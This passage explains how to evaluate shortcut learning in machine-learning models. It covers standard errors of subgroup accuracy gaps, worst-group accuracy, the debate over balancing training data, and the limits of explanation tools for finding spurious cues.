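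A regression can adjust for several properties at once. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does this for software that helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. Error rates differ between clinical guidelines, so a difference between patient groups could come from the mix of guidelines that apply to them. The company therefore fits a separate baseline for each guideline and resamples the cases 1,000 times to get a confidence interval. The regression uses the data efficiently but assumes that the difference between groups is the same under every guideline.

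All these methods adjust only for properties that someone has measured. A researcher can also adjust for too much. If the cue raises the model's confidence, matching items on that confidence would remove part of the effect that the test is meant to detect. Similarly, Pfohl and colleagues' results show that when groups differ only in their inputs, comparing people with the same inputs removes the gap for a poor model as well as for a good one.

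### The standard error of a gap

Once the subsets are comparable, the gap still has to be larger than chance would produce. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ on subsets of n₁ and n₂ items:

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

At the threshold that Mikula and colleagues chose for word distance, the subsets have 1,651 and 8,919 questions. With accuracies of 75% and 85%:

√(0.75 × 0.25/1,651 + 0.85 × 0.15/8,919) = √(0.0001136 + 0.0000143) = 0.0113

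The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 7.8 to 12.2. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from the smaller subset, so adding test items of the rare kind would reduce the standard error much more than adding common ones. Doubling the smaller subset would reduce it to about 0.8, while doubling the larger one would barely change it.

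The formula also shows how much noise matching adds in the made-up example. The original subsets have a gap of 12 points with a standard error of 1.8, and the matched subsets have a gap of 0 with a standard error of 2.3. Matching therefore removes a 12-point error and adds only half a point to the standard error. In small tests, the noise can make matching impractical. Reif and Schwartz found that the items that go against the cues made up 13–21% of their test sets. In a 500-item test, that would be 65 to 105 items, and at 75% accuracy, the score on those items alone would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

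Miller (2024) explains such calculations for people who test language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The formula above assumes that items are independent. This isn't quite true of SQuAD, where several questions share a passage, so one confusing passage can cause several errors. Resampling whole passages instead of single questions accounts for this.

### Worst-group accuracy

Many studies report worst-group accuracy instead of a gap. This is usually the lowest accuracy among the combinations of cue and label. In the made-up yes-or-no task at the start, it was 65%, and the agreement gap was 20 points. A model that scored 60% on every combination would have no gap but a lower worst-group accuracy. It doesn't use the cue, yet it is the worse choice for anyone who cares about the weakest group. Worst-group accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the worse side of a split, because each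 side averages several combinations.

A low score in one group isn't proof of a shortcut either. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and distinguished four problems that can lower a group's accuracy: a spurious correlation, a rare attribute, a rare label, or an attribute that never occurs in training. When the attributes were unlabelled, the methods improved worst-group accuracy only on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or rare labels.

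Chance also biases worst-group accuracy downwards. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of four groups, with 100 test items per group. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of the four will average about 76%. With 16 groups, as in CivilComments, the lowest would average about 73%. A model with no weak group can therefore seem to have one, especially when the groups are small.

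Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come at the expense of precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Take 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a disease, and for simplicity let the groups be just the sick and the healthy:

| Model | Sick patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% | 70% | 41% |
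| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 8% |

Model B has a much better worst group, but 92% of its alarms are false.

A gap for one cue and worst-group accuracy can even move in opposite directions, as Li and colleagues found with UrbanCars. In Alavi's linear model, an answer is right if the features that support it outweigh those that oppose it. Give the car a weight of 1.5, the background 2 and the object 1:

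| Cue removed | Only the background conflicts | Only the object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5 (right) | 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5 (right) | 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 (wrong) |
| Object | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 (right) | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Background | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 (right) | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 (right) | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 (right) |

Removing the object makes one group worse, although the worst total improves from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more cues. He also shows that it is enough to remove the strongest cues until the intended feature outweighs the rest. In the bottom row, the model classifies every group correctly and all the gaps are zero, but it still gives the object a weight of 1. If another cue appeared that also conflicted with the label, that weight could again make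 the answer wrong.

### The dispute over balancing the training data

Test sets need items that contradict the cue. Researchers disagree about whether training sets should be balanced as well, by discarding items where the cue leads to the right answer or adding items where it leads to the wrong one. Supporters of balancing argue that a model is less likely to learn a cue that doesn't help in training.

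Reif and Schwartz argue that balancing mostly hides the problem. A filter removes only the cues it can detect, and models can learn subtler ones that remain in both the training and test data. For research on robustness, they recommend instead training on items that fit the cues and testing on items that don't.

They used three methods to find the items that don't fit. The first used a hypothesis-only model, as in the earlier work on sentence pairs. The second picked the items that a model was slowest to learn. The third sorted items into ten clusters by a trained model's internal features and picked those whose label was unusual for their cluster. The table shows how RoBERTa-Large did on these unusual items after training on different datasets. QQP is for detecting duplicate questions, and the other datasets are for sentence-pair inference. WANLI and ANLI were designed to avoid the familiar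 cues.

| Dataset | Trained on everything | Trained on a random part | Trained without unusual items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP | 73.5% | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| WANLI | 60.2% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| ANLI | 44.3% | 44.2% | 12.3% |

Each row uses the same test items throughout, so their natural difficulty can't explain the drop. The random part is as large as the training set without unusual items, so having less data can't explain it either. Averaged over the three methods, training without the unusual items lowered accuracy on the ordinary, full test sets by only 1 to 4 points.

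The results for WANLI and ANLI support the claim that cues remain after careful data collection, but they don't show how much a normally trained model relies on those cues. Without the exceptions, the shortcut fits the training data about as well as the intended rule does, so the last column shows which of the two the model learns in that situation.

Putting back a fifth of the unusual items recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but the gains then slowed, and even putting back 70% didn't restore the original level. When applied to the biased MNLI training set, a debiasing method raised accuracy from 50.5% to only 50.7%, and a data filter raised it to only 51.4%.

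The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants a reliable model should keep the exceptions in the training data and look for more. But a biased training set is better for testing whether a new training method resists shortcuts, because a balanced one makes the task easier for every method. Reif and Schwartz themselves advise against collecting biased data on purpose.

### Explanation tools and unknown cues

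Comparing accuracy on subsets requires knowing which cue to test. Explanation tools try to show what a model's answer depends on, so they might reveal a cue that no one had suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested these tools on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. In images of hands, knees and dogs, they gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

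To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They then tried three kinds of tool:

- Attribution maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer.
- TCAV measures how strongly the answer responds to a concept that the user names.
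- Influence rankings list the training images that most affected the answer.

When the researchers knew the cue and could see it, the maps and TCAV usually revealed it. Neither reliably revealed the blurred background. The maps also falsely highlighted the tag in networks that didn't use it, an error TCAV was less prone to.

In another test, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some were told beforehand about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on such a cue.

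| Tool | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 |

The tools made people somewhat warier, but only those who had TCAV and knew about the cues clearly rejected the classifier. So the tools worked best for people who already had a particular shortcut in mind, and those people could also have tested it by comparing subsets or editing the images.

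A map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. A map of a misclassified picture without the patch gave no sign of the problem, because the cause was in the training data. Comparing pictures with and without the patch would reveal the problem, but only someone who had thought of the patch would know to make that comparison.

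Newer methods combine maps from many images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use signs of a person's sex to judge hair colour or diagnose disease. They compare the tested network with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. They rank image regions by their importance to each network across the whole test set. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's is, the tested network may be using the same cues as the sex predictor.

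This method can work even when people can't see which features of a brain scan indicate a person's sex, whereas inspecting single maps would fail in that case. But it requires the sex of each person in the data, so it tests a named attribute, as a subset comparison does. Its evidence is also correlational, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to find groups of images on which a model may be taking a shortcut. One type of network got 63.5% wrong in the fifth of images that the method rated riskiest on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 57.1% wrong in the riskiest fifth on CheXpert. The images in that fifth varied between separately trained networks, but their error rates were high each time. A group with many errors may consist of images that are hard for any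 model, so someone has to work out what the images have in common and then compare them with equally difficult images that lack it.
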